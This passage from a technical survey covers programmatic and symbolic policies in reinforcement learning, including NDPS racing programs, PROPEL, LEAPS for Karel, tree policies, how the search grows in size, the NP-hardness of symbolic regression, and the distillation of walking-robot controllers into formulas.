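Landajuela and colleagues describe anchoring as distilling a network, but even with anchoring, DSP scores formulas only by their returns, not by their agreement with the network's outputs. In the early stages, a formula for Hopper's knee has to work with the network's control of the hip and ankle. This may or may not give it a gait similar to the network's.

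These formulas can describe the task. In the ten cart-pole searches by Hein and colleagues, the formulas agreed on which inputs mattered and on the approximate ratios between their coefficients. None of the searches used the network's actions, so the agreement reflects what balancing a pole requires. An engineer who plans to replace the network with the formula needs nothing more. Someone who has to explain a network already in use would still have to measure the formula's fidelity to it state by state, and that fidelity might be low.

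## Writing the policy as a program

A program can do more than a single formula. It can switch between rules, repeat an action until a reading changes, store earlier readings, and call a named subroutine, such as a standard controller that engineers already trust.

Allowing if-statements makes the search much larger. A small language for the pendulum, with its three inputs, one constant to fit, addition and multiplication, contains 36 expressions of at most two levels and 2,596 of at most three. Adding an if-statement that compares two expressions and then picks one of two others raises these counts to 292 and about 7.3 billion, because the if-statement has four places to fill.

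Constants inside conditions are also hard to fit. A small change to a coefficient in a formula changes the action slightly, but a small change to the threshold in "if $\cos\theta > 0.9$" has no effect in most states and switches to another rule in a few. Derivatives are therefore little help in fitting the threshold. A loop may also never finish, in which case the search has to stop it.

### A racing controller with holes in it

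Verma and colleagues kept the search manageable by deciding most of the program's structure themselves. The policy drives a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. It receives 29 sensor readings and sets the steering and acceleration.

Verma and colleagues expected a few PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers to drive the car well. A PID controller adjusts its output to hold one reading at a target value. The output is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the latest change in the reading. They did not know the right constants or when the car should switch controllers, so they left these as holes in a *sketch*, a partial program that the search completes. In their sketch, a policy is either a PID controller or an if-statement that chooses between two policies. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the latest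 sensor readings with zero, and an if-statement can join several conditions with "and" or "or".

The sketch excludes nearly every program the underlying language can express. If a program has no if-statement and its three terms read the same sensor, the only structural choice is which of the 29 sensors to read.

For acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, the search returned a program equivalent to

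$$a = 3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{4}(g - r_{t-k}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the latest engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The target $g$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42 and the car is off centre, the output is about −0.08. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term alone contributes −0.49. The program therefore mainly damps sudden changes in engine speed, although the if-statement comes first and looks more important.

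### Neurally directed program search

The algorithm that fills the holes is called neurally directed program search (NDPS). It uses both a trained network and the reward.

1. The network drives a lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The algorithm lists programs that fit the sketch, shortest first, and fits their constants to the network's actions. It then races the closest imitators and keeps the one with the highest reward.
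3. This program drives a lap, and the network labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger.
4. The algorithm makes variants of the program by deleting parts of it and filling the gaps with other pieces that the sketch allows. It fits the constants again and moves to the variant closest to the network.
5. The new program races. If the reward has improved, the algorithm goes back to step 3. Otherwise it stops and returns the previous program.

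Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. In this table of lap times, "none" means a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish the race.

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the teacher | 2:07.09 | none |
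| NDPS without step 3 | none | none |
| NDPS without the sketch | none | none |

The program was 13 percent slower than its teacher on the easy track and 45 percent slower on Aalborg. The sketch and the extra laps were essential, but the if-statements hardly mattered. In the program above, the condition holds in only a thousandth of the track position's normal range of −1 to 1, and even then it only raises the target slightly, so the cars were mostly running on one PID controller for each action.

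The failure without a teacher is evidence about one simple search from 2018, and later methods such as ESPL use reward far more efficiently.

The program had some advantages over the network. Its steering on Aalborg varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.25 compared with 0.90. When the researchers blocked the engine-speed and position readings half the time, the program drove 1,477 metres before crashing and the network drove 71. The researchers also used standard verification software to prove a limit on how abruptly the program can change the acceleration while the engine speed is nearly steady.

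NDPS did less well on cart-pole. With the better of two ways of fitting constants, its programs averaged 183 out of 200, below the 195 at which the task counts as solved. The network averaged 198. One of the programs makes simple use of memory by summing recent cart positions. It pushes left if the sum exceeds the pole's angular velocity, and otherwise pushes right.

### Tracks the car had not seen

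Verma and colleagues then ran the same controllers on four other tracks. The program finished all four, but the network crashed on every one. On Ruudskogen it crashed after 3,232 metres, about 40 metres short of a full lap. People have often used this result as evidence that programs generalise better than networks.

A simpler explanation is that the program finished because it drove slowly. To test this, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, trained new networks with a more cautious reward:

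$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

$V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. $\beta$ is 1 in the original reward and 0.5 in the cautious one. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is $V(\beta - |d|)$. Halving $\beta$ therefore halves how far the car can drift from the centre line before extra speed lowers the reward.

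| Training track | Unseen track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

The last column includes only networks that had learned to finish their training track. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 networks on the easy track and 15 on Aalborg, but most of them never learned to finish.

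On the easy training track, the program took 1:01 per lap and the cautious networks took 1:17, yet the program still finished both unseen tracks. Slow driving is therefore probably not the whole explanation for transfer. But the experiment does show that a network can transfer to these tracks, and that comparing a fast controller with a slow one is weak evidence about programs and networks in general.

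### PROPEL: training the teacher around the program

A network that trains alone may end up driving in a way that no short program can reproduce. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by keeping the teacher close to the current program. Their method, PROPEL, combines the two in a mixed policy:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

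Here $\pi$ is the program, $f$ is a network and $\lambda$ is a small number. In the first step, PROPEL holds the program fixed and trains the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the network learns a correction to the program. For example, if the program takes corners too wide, the network can learn to add steering there and leave the rest of the program's behaviour alone.

In the second step, PROPEL searches for the program that best imitates the sum, using the same kind of search and repeated data collection as NDPS. It then discards the old network and trains a new correction for the new program. The first step moves through the space of all policies in a direction that improves the return. The second step is a *projection*, which finds the nearest policy that the language can express.

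The accompanying theory bounds how much worse the programs are, averaged over $T$ rounds, than the best program in the language. The gap is at most of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ measures the error in the projection, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ measure the noise and the bias in the gradient (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the racing reward). The errors don't build up from round to round, but more rounds can't remove them. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the square root is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.10. The proof also assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, roughly a bowl with no separate valleys to get stuck in, and driving a car is unlikely to satisfy that.

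The experiments covered five tracks with 25 runs on each. The table gives median lap times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed.

| Track | Hand-written start | Network | NDPS | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
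| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine 2 | 403 (0%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than those of NDPS on every track and crashed less often. The speed gain, 6 to 13 percent on the first three tracks, is easier to interpret than the difference in crashes, which depends heavily on the starting point. NDPS imitates a network that often crashes, whereas PROPEL in this table starts from a slow hand-written PID controller that never does. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks. Even so, PROPEL cut the hand-written controller's lap time on G-Track by more than two thirds.

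The same study tested every controller on the four tracks it had not trained on, for a total of 20 combinations. The programs usually finished in ten of them and the networks in two, where the networks were faster than the corresponding programs. Programs trained on Aalborg crashed on Alpine 2, which the 2018 program had finished, so transfer to new tracks is less reliable than the first experiment suggested.

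### Growing a pendulum program by small edits

NDPS needs someone to write a good sketch. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark tried a more general language in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022). Their search picks one part of the current program and tries replacing it with every small expression of the same type, so a number can replace a number but not a true-or-false condition. The replacement may contain the old part, which lets the program grow. The search repeats this for every part and keeps the version that best imitates the teacher.

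Small edits require far fewer evaluations than a deeper search. In a warm-up test on random programs, one round with replacements up to five levels deep took about as many evaluations as twenty rounds limited to four levels.

The teacher was a pendulum network with two hidden layers of 24 units. After four rounds, in which the programs also contributed new states for the network to label, the search found a program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it:

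$$a = \cos\theta \cdot \cos\bigl(e^{\operatorname{sign}(\omega + e^{2\sin\theta} - 1)}\bigr)$$

(The paper lists the sine as the first input, but its hand-written controller makes sense only if the cosine comes first, as it does here.)

The sign in this expression is nearly always 1 or −1, so the outer cosine is either $\cos(e) = -0.91$ or $\cos(1/e) = 0.93$. The expression therefore acts as an if-statement. If $\omega + e^{2\sin\theta} - 1$ is positive, it applies $-0.91\cos\theta$, and otherwise it applies $0.93\cos\theta$, where 1 is the motor's full torque. Near the top, $e^{2\sin\theta} - 1$ is about $2\sin\theta$, so the program resembles the smooth pendulum formulas, which multiply $-\cos\theta$ by a weighted sum of $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$, except that it uses only the sign of the sum and applies nearly full torque.

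By round 56, the program had grown to 121 tokens. It imitated the network more closely, but its return was only slightly higher. A search that optimizes for imitation doesn't stop when it finds a short program that already controls the pendulum, so someone has to choose that program from the earlier rounds.

### LEAPS: a map of programs

Loops matter most in tasks with repeated steps. Karel is a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. The robot can sense only whether the neighbouring cells are clear and whether there is a marker in its own cell. A program for climbing a staircase can repeat the same four actions until the robot reaches the top, however long the staircase is.

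*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, a method that searches for such programs using reward alone. Changing one word in a program can change its behaviour completely, so LEAPS first builds a smoother space of programs and then searches it.

For the first stage, Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 of them for training. An encoder network turns each program into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a program. One part of the training loss compares the text of the decoded program with the original. But programs with different text can do the same thing, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move", so a second part runs both programs and compares their actions. A third part trains another network to predict the program's actions from the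 numbers. Together, these losses tend to give similar lists of numbers to programs that behave alike.

In the second stage, the algorithm samples points on the map, decodes each into a program, runs the programs on the task, and concentrates the next samples around the points whose programs scored best. The search needs no teacher, and the same map can be used for every Karel task.

LEAPS had the highest average return, or tied for it, on five of six tasks. The exception was Harvester, in which the robot must collect a marker from every cell. A program for this task is longer and more complex than most of the training programs, so it lies outside the region of program space that LEAPS learned well. On the hardest task, cleaning a house, LEAPS scored only 0.18 out of 1, but no other method scored above 0.07. People could also easily improve the programs by hand, and three edits to programs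 for three tasks raised the reward by 97 percent on average.

On a staircase and a maze in grids of 100 by 100 cells, the programs from small grids still scored 1.00, and the networks scored almost nothing. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated this comparison too, giving a small network the robot's local sensor readings and its last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have the same readings as one coming down. A running program doesn't need this input because its place in the code already records what it was doing.

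| Task | LEAPS: small grid / large grid | Network that sees the whole grid | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

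The small network equals or beats LEAPS everywhere in this table. The original comparison had mixed two differences, between programs and networks and between a few relevant inputs and many irrelevant ones. (In at least the staircase and maze tests, the whole-grid network also had to train from scratch on the large grid, because its input had changed size. Its zeros there reflect a failure to learn.)

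The results for parking are less clear. The car has to leave a tight space by going forward and back several times. In 2020, Inala and colleagues introduced a method that writes the policy as a *state machine*. The program is always in one of a few modes, such as "forward and left", and moves to the next when a condition is met, such as "less than 0.30 from the car in front". Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks, then tested them in tighter spaces. Two state machines solved all 100 test cases, and no network did. But neither method was reliable on average, with success rates of 16 percent for the state machines and 18 percent for the networks.

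### Predicting the next piece of a program

In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) replace the search on the map with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They treat writing a Karel program as a game in which each move expands one unfinished part according to the grammar, and the reward is the finished program's return. They train the transformer on the 50,000 programs from Trivedi and colleagues to predict the next expansion, given a target return.

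The transformer's best programs scored at least as well as LEAPS on five of six tasks and worse on TopOff (0.66 compared with 0.80). It tried 28 to 63 different programs per task, whereas LEAPS tried 295 to 30,278. Krishnan and colleagues call this much more sample-efficient. But the count may overstate this advantage, because the transformer learns from programs labelled with their returns, so someone presumably had to run the training programs on each task first. The transformer's scores are also reported without any measure of spread, and most of its leads are smaller than the variation between LEAPS runs.

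The same study learns rules for choosing chess moves from 1,297 moves by beginners. Each rule is a short list of logical conditions, such as "after this move, the piece attacks two others". On 100 further moves, the rules came closer to the beginners' choices than random play did, as measured with the chess engine Stockfish, but random play is a weak baseline. The chess rules imitate people and the Karel programs are built to earn reward, so neither experiment copies a trained network.

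### Decision trees

Decision trees, such as VIPER's, are the simplest kind of program, consisting of nested if-statements without loops or memory. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so some simple rules take many tests to express. In Pong, for example, a sensible rule is to move up when the ball is above the paddle. The tree can compare each height only with fixed numbers, so it needs many tests to approximate this rule.

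Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by letting the tree test the difference between any two inputs, so "ball height minus paddle height is greater than 0" is a single test. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a network by collecting data repeatedly, limits the number of leaves, and prints the best tree as Python code. For Atari games, the inputs are lists of objects and their coordinates.

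Programs with as few as 16 nodes beat their networks on classic control tasks and on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. Ordinary trees without the differences did not come close to the networks' performance on Atari, even with many nodes. The method takes minutes, and the 64-node programs choose an action in 79 microseconds on average, compared with 466 for the networks.

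On the simulated robots, the programs matched the networks on half-cheetah and a swimmer but failed on Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker. One likely reason is that Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, while half-cheetah and the swimmer can carry on after a clumsy action. A tree also switches between fixed sets of torques, and 64 nodes allow at most about 32 sets, which is coarse for a robot that has to balance. ESPL's formulas did well on another version of Hopper, so short policies in general can still work there.

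Kohler and colleagues also found no benefit from VIPER's weighting of critical states. On Pong, weighted and unweighted trees of equal size performed about equally, whereas Bastani and colleagues had reported a large difference. Kohler and colleagues' trees could test differences, had a limit on leaves, and played the original Atari version of the game, and any of these changes may explain the disagreement.

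### Training the program itself

The remaining way to avoid a poor copy is not to make one. Qiu and Zhu do this for general programs by making the choice of structure continuous. Suppose a hole in a pendulum program could contain either $\sin\theta$ or $\omega$. Their method puts a weighted mixture there, say $0.5\sin\theta + 0.5\,\omega$, and lets training change the weights. An if-statement becomes a mixture too. For a condition $b > 0$ with branches $p$ and $q$, the smooth version is

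$$\sigma(b)\,p + (1 - \sigma(b))\,q$$

where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $b$ increases. Every part of the program now has a usable gradient, so ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust the structure and the constants together, without a teacher. At the end, the algorithm keeps the options with the largest weights. Qiu and Zhu also learn small programs for basic skills and combine them into larger programs for new tasks, much as a programmer reuses subroutines.

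The final step, turning the smooth mixture into an ordinary if-statement, can undo some of the training. Suppose $\sigma(b)$ is 0.6 in some state, and the two branches apply torques of 2 and −2. The smooth program applies $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$, while the if-statement applies 2. If the controller relied on gentle pushes near the top, this change may make the rod overshoot.

SYMPOL, the method of Marton, Grams and colleagues, avoids this for decision trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes the underlying technique. Every test gives a firm yes or no when the tree acts, but training uses the slope of a smooth version of the test, much as ESPL does for its connections. Each node has an adjustable weight and a threshold for every input, and tests only the input with the largest weight. The user therefore gets the same tree that collected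 the reward during training.

Gradient training also adjusts all the tests together, so it can revise the first test after the later ones have changed. The usual algorithm for building trees picks the test that looks best on its own and fixes it before moving down to the next, so an early choice can make the whole tree worse. The drawback of gradient training is that the depth has to be set in advance, and a full tree of depth five already has 31 tests and 32 leaves.

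Marton describes the result as interpretable reinforcement learning without information loss. This is accurate in that there is no conversion step where information could be lost, but a small tree still can't do everything a network can. On the pendulum, it has to replace a smooth control law with a few fixed torques, however it learns them.

### Programs from language models

Because language models are trained on a great deal of code, they can propose a whole program instead of assembling one symbol by symbol. The search then doesn't need a hand-designed language. *Code to Control* uses a language model to write robot controllers with adjustable constants, and Rajabpour and colleagues used one to write a maze policy in Python.

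The maze has few walls, so an agent can't solve it by following the wall on its right, as it could in ordinary Karel mazes. It has to remember where it has been. The researchers used FunSearch, in which a language model (here Qwen 2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters) writes new programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best ones for further rounds. They scored each program by its return in the maze and used no teacher network.

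After 21 rounds, the model wrote breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. This program scored 1.00 on both the 20-by-20 training maze and 100-by-100 mazes. A recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

The comparison is uneven. As Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge, breadth-first search jumps between distant cells as it explores, which a robot in a real maze couldn't do. The FunSearch result comes from a single run, and the model must have seen the algorithm many times in its training data. The result is a good demonstration that a language model can recognise which known algorithm fits a task, but this maze can't be used to test the harder question of whether one can find a controller that isn't already in textbooks.

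## How the search grows with inputs, actions and length

Nearly all the formulas and programs described so far control systems with at most four action dimensions. A four-legged robot usually has twelve, along with dozens of inputs. Searches often fail on systems of that size, partly because the number of possible formulas grows quickly.

### Counting the candidates

A generator like DSP's writes a formula as a sequence of tokens. If its library contains $|L|$ tokens and each formula may use up to $k$ of them, there are at most $|L|^k$ formulas, because each position has at most $|L|$ choices. This limit includes formulas shorter than $k$ tokens. In this notation no complete formula is the beginning of a longer one, so padding a short formula to $k$ tokens gives it a sequence that no other formula uses.

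A policy with $n$ action dimensions needs $n$ formulas, and every combination of formulas is a separate candidate. A joint search therefore has up to

$$\bigl(|L|^k\bigr)^n = |L|^{nk}$$

candidates. Anchoring, in which a network supplies the actions that have no formula yet, turns this product into a sum of $n$ separate searches, with at most $n\,|L|^k$ candidates in total.

DSP's library has 11 tokens besides the inputs: four arithmetic operators, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm, and the constants 0.1, 1 and 5. The following bounds are for formulas of up to 30 tokens.

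| Search | Tokens in the library | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 14 | $14^{30} \approx 10^{34}$ |
| One BipedalWalker action | 35 | $35^{30} \approx 10^{46}$ |
| Four BipedalWalker actions, one at a time | 35 | $4 \times 35^{30} \approx 10^{47}$ |
| Four BipedalWalker actions, jointly | 35 | $35^{120} \approx 10^{185}$ |

Extra inputs enlarge the search less than extra length or extra actions do. Doubling the walker's inputs from 24 to 48 multiplies the bound for one action by about six million. Doubling the length limit squares that bound, and doubling the number of actions squares the bound for a joint search.

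### Why the bound overstates the difficulty

Most sequences of tokens aren't formulas. A sequence of thirty plus signs, for example, has no inputs to add. Counting only complete expression trees reduces the pendulum's total from $10^{34}$ to about $10^{32}$. The reduction is larger for BipedalWalker because most of its tokens are inputs, and a sequence with too many inputs ends early. This leaves about $10^{40}$ possible trees for one action and about $10^{159}$ for four actions together.

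Many of these trees also compute the same function. For example, $x(x + p)$ and $px + x^2$ are equivalent if $p$ is a constant to be fitted. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) listed every expression with one input and up to ten nodes that can be built from a small set of operators. They found about fifty trees for each distinct expression, and the ratio grows exponentially with length.

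Even with duplicates removed, trying every expression is impractical. Kronberger and colleagues counted 80,407 distinct expressions with up to ten nodes and 1,083,803 with up to twelve, so each extra node multiplied the number by about 3.7. At that rate, a single input would give around $10^{16}$ expressions with up to thirty nodes. Fitting the constants of the distinct expressions to one data set of galaxy measurements took about five days on 320 processor cores. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes another way to keep the search finite, which uses a restrictive grammar, discards equivalent expressions, and limits how often the inputs may appear rather than the total number of symbols.

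In the runs by Kronberger and colleagues, genetic programming explored only a small fraction of the distinct expressions and kept returning to expressions equivalent to ones it had already tried. For short expressions, it was less likely to find the best one than a random search through a list of the distinct expressions. The random search had the advantage of this prebuilt list, which took five to ten hours to build for expressions of up to twelve nodes. The genetic-programming system was a modified teaching-style program, and PySR may produce fewer duplicates because it simplifies expressions during the search.

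The bound's most misleading assumption is that a search has to find one particular formula. Many formulas can control a walker, and testing a mediocre one helps guide the search. DSP used 400,000 episodes on BipedalWalker, so it tested at most 400,000 formulas in that search, yet its policy scored about as well as the networks. Its published formulas are also short, averaging about eight tokens per action across the benchmark. At that length, BipedalWalker has $35^8$, or about two trillion, possible token sequences per action, which is far more than anyone can simulate but far fewer than $10^{46}$.

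The count is too low in one respect, because it includes only three constants. A real controller may need a coefficient such as 8.39, so each formula in the count represents a family of controllers with different coefficients.

### Symbolic regression is NP-hard

A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard. There are $n!$ ways to arrange $n$ names, but a computer can sort them without trying each arrangement. An algorithm might similarly find the best formula without trying every candidate.

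The proof in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) makes this unlikely. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

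The proof starts from unbounded subset sum, a problem already known to be hard. The task is to decide whether a given set of whole numbers can add up to a target if each number can be used any number of times. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not to 29.

Virgolin and Pissis turn this into symbolic regression with a single data point. The inputs are $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 10$ and $x_3 = 15$, and the output is the target. The only operator is addition, so every formula is a sum of inputs, such as $x_1 + x_1 + x_3$. Every formula gives a whole number, so an error below 1 must be zero. The formula $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ fits a target of 31 exactly, but the best formula for a target of 29 is off by 1.

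An algorithm that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly. The result also holds if formulas may include an added constant. Virgolin and Pissis add a second data point where all the inputs and the output are zero, so any nonzero constant causes an error there, and they lower the error threshold to match.

The same difficulty applies to searching by reward. In an environment that lasts one step and penalises the distance between the action and a target, finding the formula with the highest return is the same problem as regression.

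### What the proof does not imply

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and the cases in this proof are very unlike control problems. Subset sum is difficult only when the numbers have very many digits. For numbers of moderate size, a program can solve it quickly by starting from zero and marking each total it can reach. Sensor readings have only a few meaningful digits, and a data set for a policy has thousands of rows, while the one in the proof has a single row.

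The theorem is also about finding the best formula. A controller only has to be good enough, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for finding a formula that balances a pole.

The proof also sets no limit on formula length. If formulas may use at most 30 tokens, all from a fixed library plus the inputs, a program can try them all in time that grows as the 30th power of the number of available tokens. This is polynomial time, which counts as fast in complexity theory but is too slow to be useful here. For short formulas, the number of candidates is therefore a better guide to the difficulty than the theorem.

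Like finding formulas, training neural networks can be NP-hard. Virgolin and Pissis note that Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training a network with only three units to label data correctly is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. People still train much larger networks because they don't need the best possible weights. Changing the problem slightly can also make it easy. If the subset-sum formula could multiply each input by any real number, instead of adding it a whole number of times, the problem would become ordinary linear regression, which has a fast exact solution. Virgolin and Pissis suggest that some practical versions of symbolic regression may also have fast algorithms.

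Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that sums of inputs are too simple to represent the formulas people look for. They offer a second proof, in which a formula is a tree inside a large graph of operators and inputs, and finding the right tree is a known hard problem. Their objection is partly fair, because the original proof relies on a particular choice of operators and so doesn't directly cover a search whose library must contain multiplication and sines. But their own argument seems to run in the wrong direction. Proving symbolic regression hard requires showing how to turn any case of the hard problem into a regression problem. Song and colleagues mainly show how to describe regression as a tree problem, which can be done for an easy problem too.

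### Walkers with up to 128 legs

In *Addressing Dimensional Scaling in Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Locomotion Policies*, Fransen, Bowden and Hadfield (2025) directly test how the methods scale by building versions of BipedalWalker with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 legs. Each leg has two joints, so the number of action dimensions rises from 4 to 256.

The paper proposing Fast Symbolic Policy (FSP) compared it with DSP and an ordinary neural network. FSP's generator writes all the formulas in parallel, adding one token to each at every step, and the complete set then controls the walker. FSP needs no pre-trained network, but it must search for all the formulas jointly, which anchoring avoids.

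They also tested Dim-X, in which all the legs share one formula for the hip and one for the knee. Each leg's formulas receive the hull's position, the terrain readings, that leg's joint readings, and a clock signal with a separate offset for each leg, so that the legs can step at different times.

The table gives the distance covered in 1,000 steps.

| Method | 2 legs | 8 legs | 16 legs | 32 legs | 128 legs |
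|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 21.5 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| DSP | 21.3 | 19.7 | 9.4 | – | – |
| FSP | 20.7 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Neural network, shared legs | 20.2 | 18.2 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| DSP, shared legs | 19.9 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| FSP, shared legs | 21.4 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

Without sharing, DSP's distance falls from 21.3 with two legs to 9.4 with sixteen, and Fransen and colleagues did not train it on larger walkers. FSP does badly from eight legs onwards, which they attribute to the exponential growth of the search space and to limited training, since FSP had 1,000 iterations in total while DSP had 1,000 for each action dimension. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of searching jointly from the effect of having fewer iterations. FSP also reached 21.5 with four legs, a joint search over eight formulas for which the bound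 exceeds $10^{370}$, so the bound doesn't predict where a search will start to fail.

With 128 legs, sharing raises FSP's distance from 0.2 to 14.3. It also raises the neural network's distance from 2.0 to 13.8, so most of the gain comes from the walker's symmetry and little from using formulas. FSP's formulas slightly outperform the shared network at every size in the table, which is a good result for such short policies, but the table doesn't include variation between training runs.

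Sharing helps so much because it shrinks the bound from the counting argument. If each leg has the same five readings as in the standard task, the 128-legged walker has 655 inputs, including the clock. A joint search over 256 formulas of 30 tokens would have a bound of about $10^{21,700}$. With sharing, there are two formulas with 20 inputs each, and the bound is about $10^{89}$.

DSP never went further than the network it started from, with or without sharing. This fits Guo and colleagues' suspicion that depending on a trained network limits the final return.

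### Training times and control times

Fransen and colleagues say that they left out the larger DSP runs because training would have taken more than 24 hours. The printed training times don't fit this explanation. DSP's time per iteration is 337 seconds with two legs and 27,350 seconds with sixteen. At 16 legs, a day is long enough for three iterations. The paper gives a total of 16,000 iterations for that walker, which would take almost 14 years. (With 32 joints and 1,000 iterations per joint, the total should arguably be 32,000.)

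The column may actually give the time for a whole training run. In that case the 16-legged run took 7.6 hours, and another increase like the previous one would have pushed the 32-legged run just past 24 hours. But that would mean the neural network learned to walk on two legs in 24 seconds, which is hard to believe. The relative times may still be useful. With two legs, FSP with sharing took about seven times as long as the shared network, and with 128 legs it took about ninety times as long, so sharing solved the problem of distance but not the problem of long training times.

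Formulas do better on the time needed to compute an action, at least on small walkers. With two legs, DSP's formulas took 16 nanoseconds and the network took 487, about 30 times as long. With 128 legs, FSP's shared formulas took 400 nanoseconds and the ordinary network took 574. The advantage shrinks because the formulas must run again for each leg, whereas all the network's outputs use the same hidden layers. A robot with hundreds of joints would gain little speed from switching to formulas.

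### A four-legged robot with twelve joints

Acero and Li tried to copy networks that control a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with a hip, thigh and calf joint on each leg. They trained one network as a teacher for each of four gaits: walking, trotting, pacing and bounding. Each teacher trained on about 205 hours of simulated experience, and each copy learned from only ten minutes.

Acero and Li's version of DAgger mixed actions from the teacher and the copy within an episode, because the standard method produced unstable gaits. The teacher chose every action in the first four episodes, every second action in the next four, then every third, and so on, down to one in eight. Acero and Li refitted the copy after each episode.

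They fitted three kinds of copy: formulas found with PySR, boosted trees, and additive models. The boosted trees add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The additive models add together one curve for each input and extra terms for some pairs of inputs. The table shows each copy's $R^2$ on held-out data, which is the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the copy explains.

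| Gait | Formulas | Boosted trees | Additive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Trot | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pace | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bound | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The boosted trees and additive models controlled the robot without any help, even though the teacher had taken part in every training episode. They often scored slightly higher than the teacher, and the boosted trees beat it by more than 10 percent at walking.

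The formulas worked only when the teacher chose some of the actions. On their own, they kept the robot going for no more than a couple of gait cycles. When the formulas and the teacher alternated actions, the scores were as good as those of the other copies, and sometimes better. Control deteriorated quickly once the teacher chose fewer than one action in six for walking and trotting, or one in four for pacing and bounding. The controller acts 50 times a second, so the formulas needed a correction roughly every tenth of a second.

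### A failed search or no short formula?

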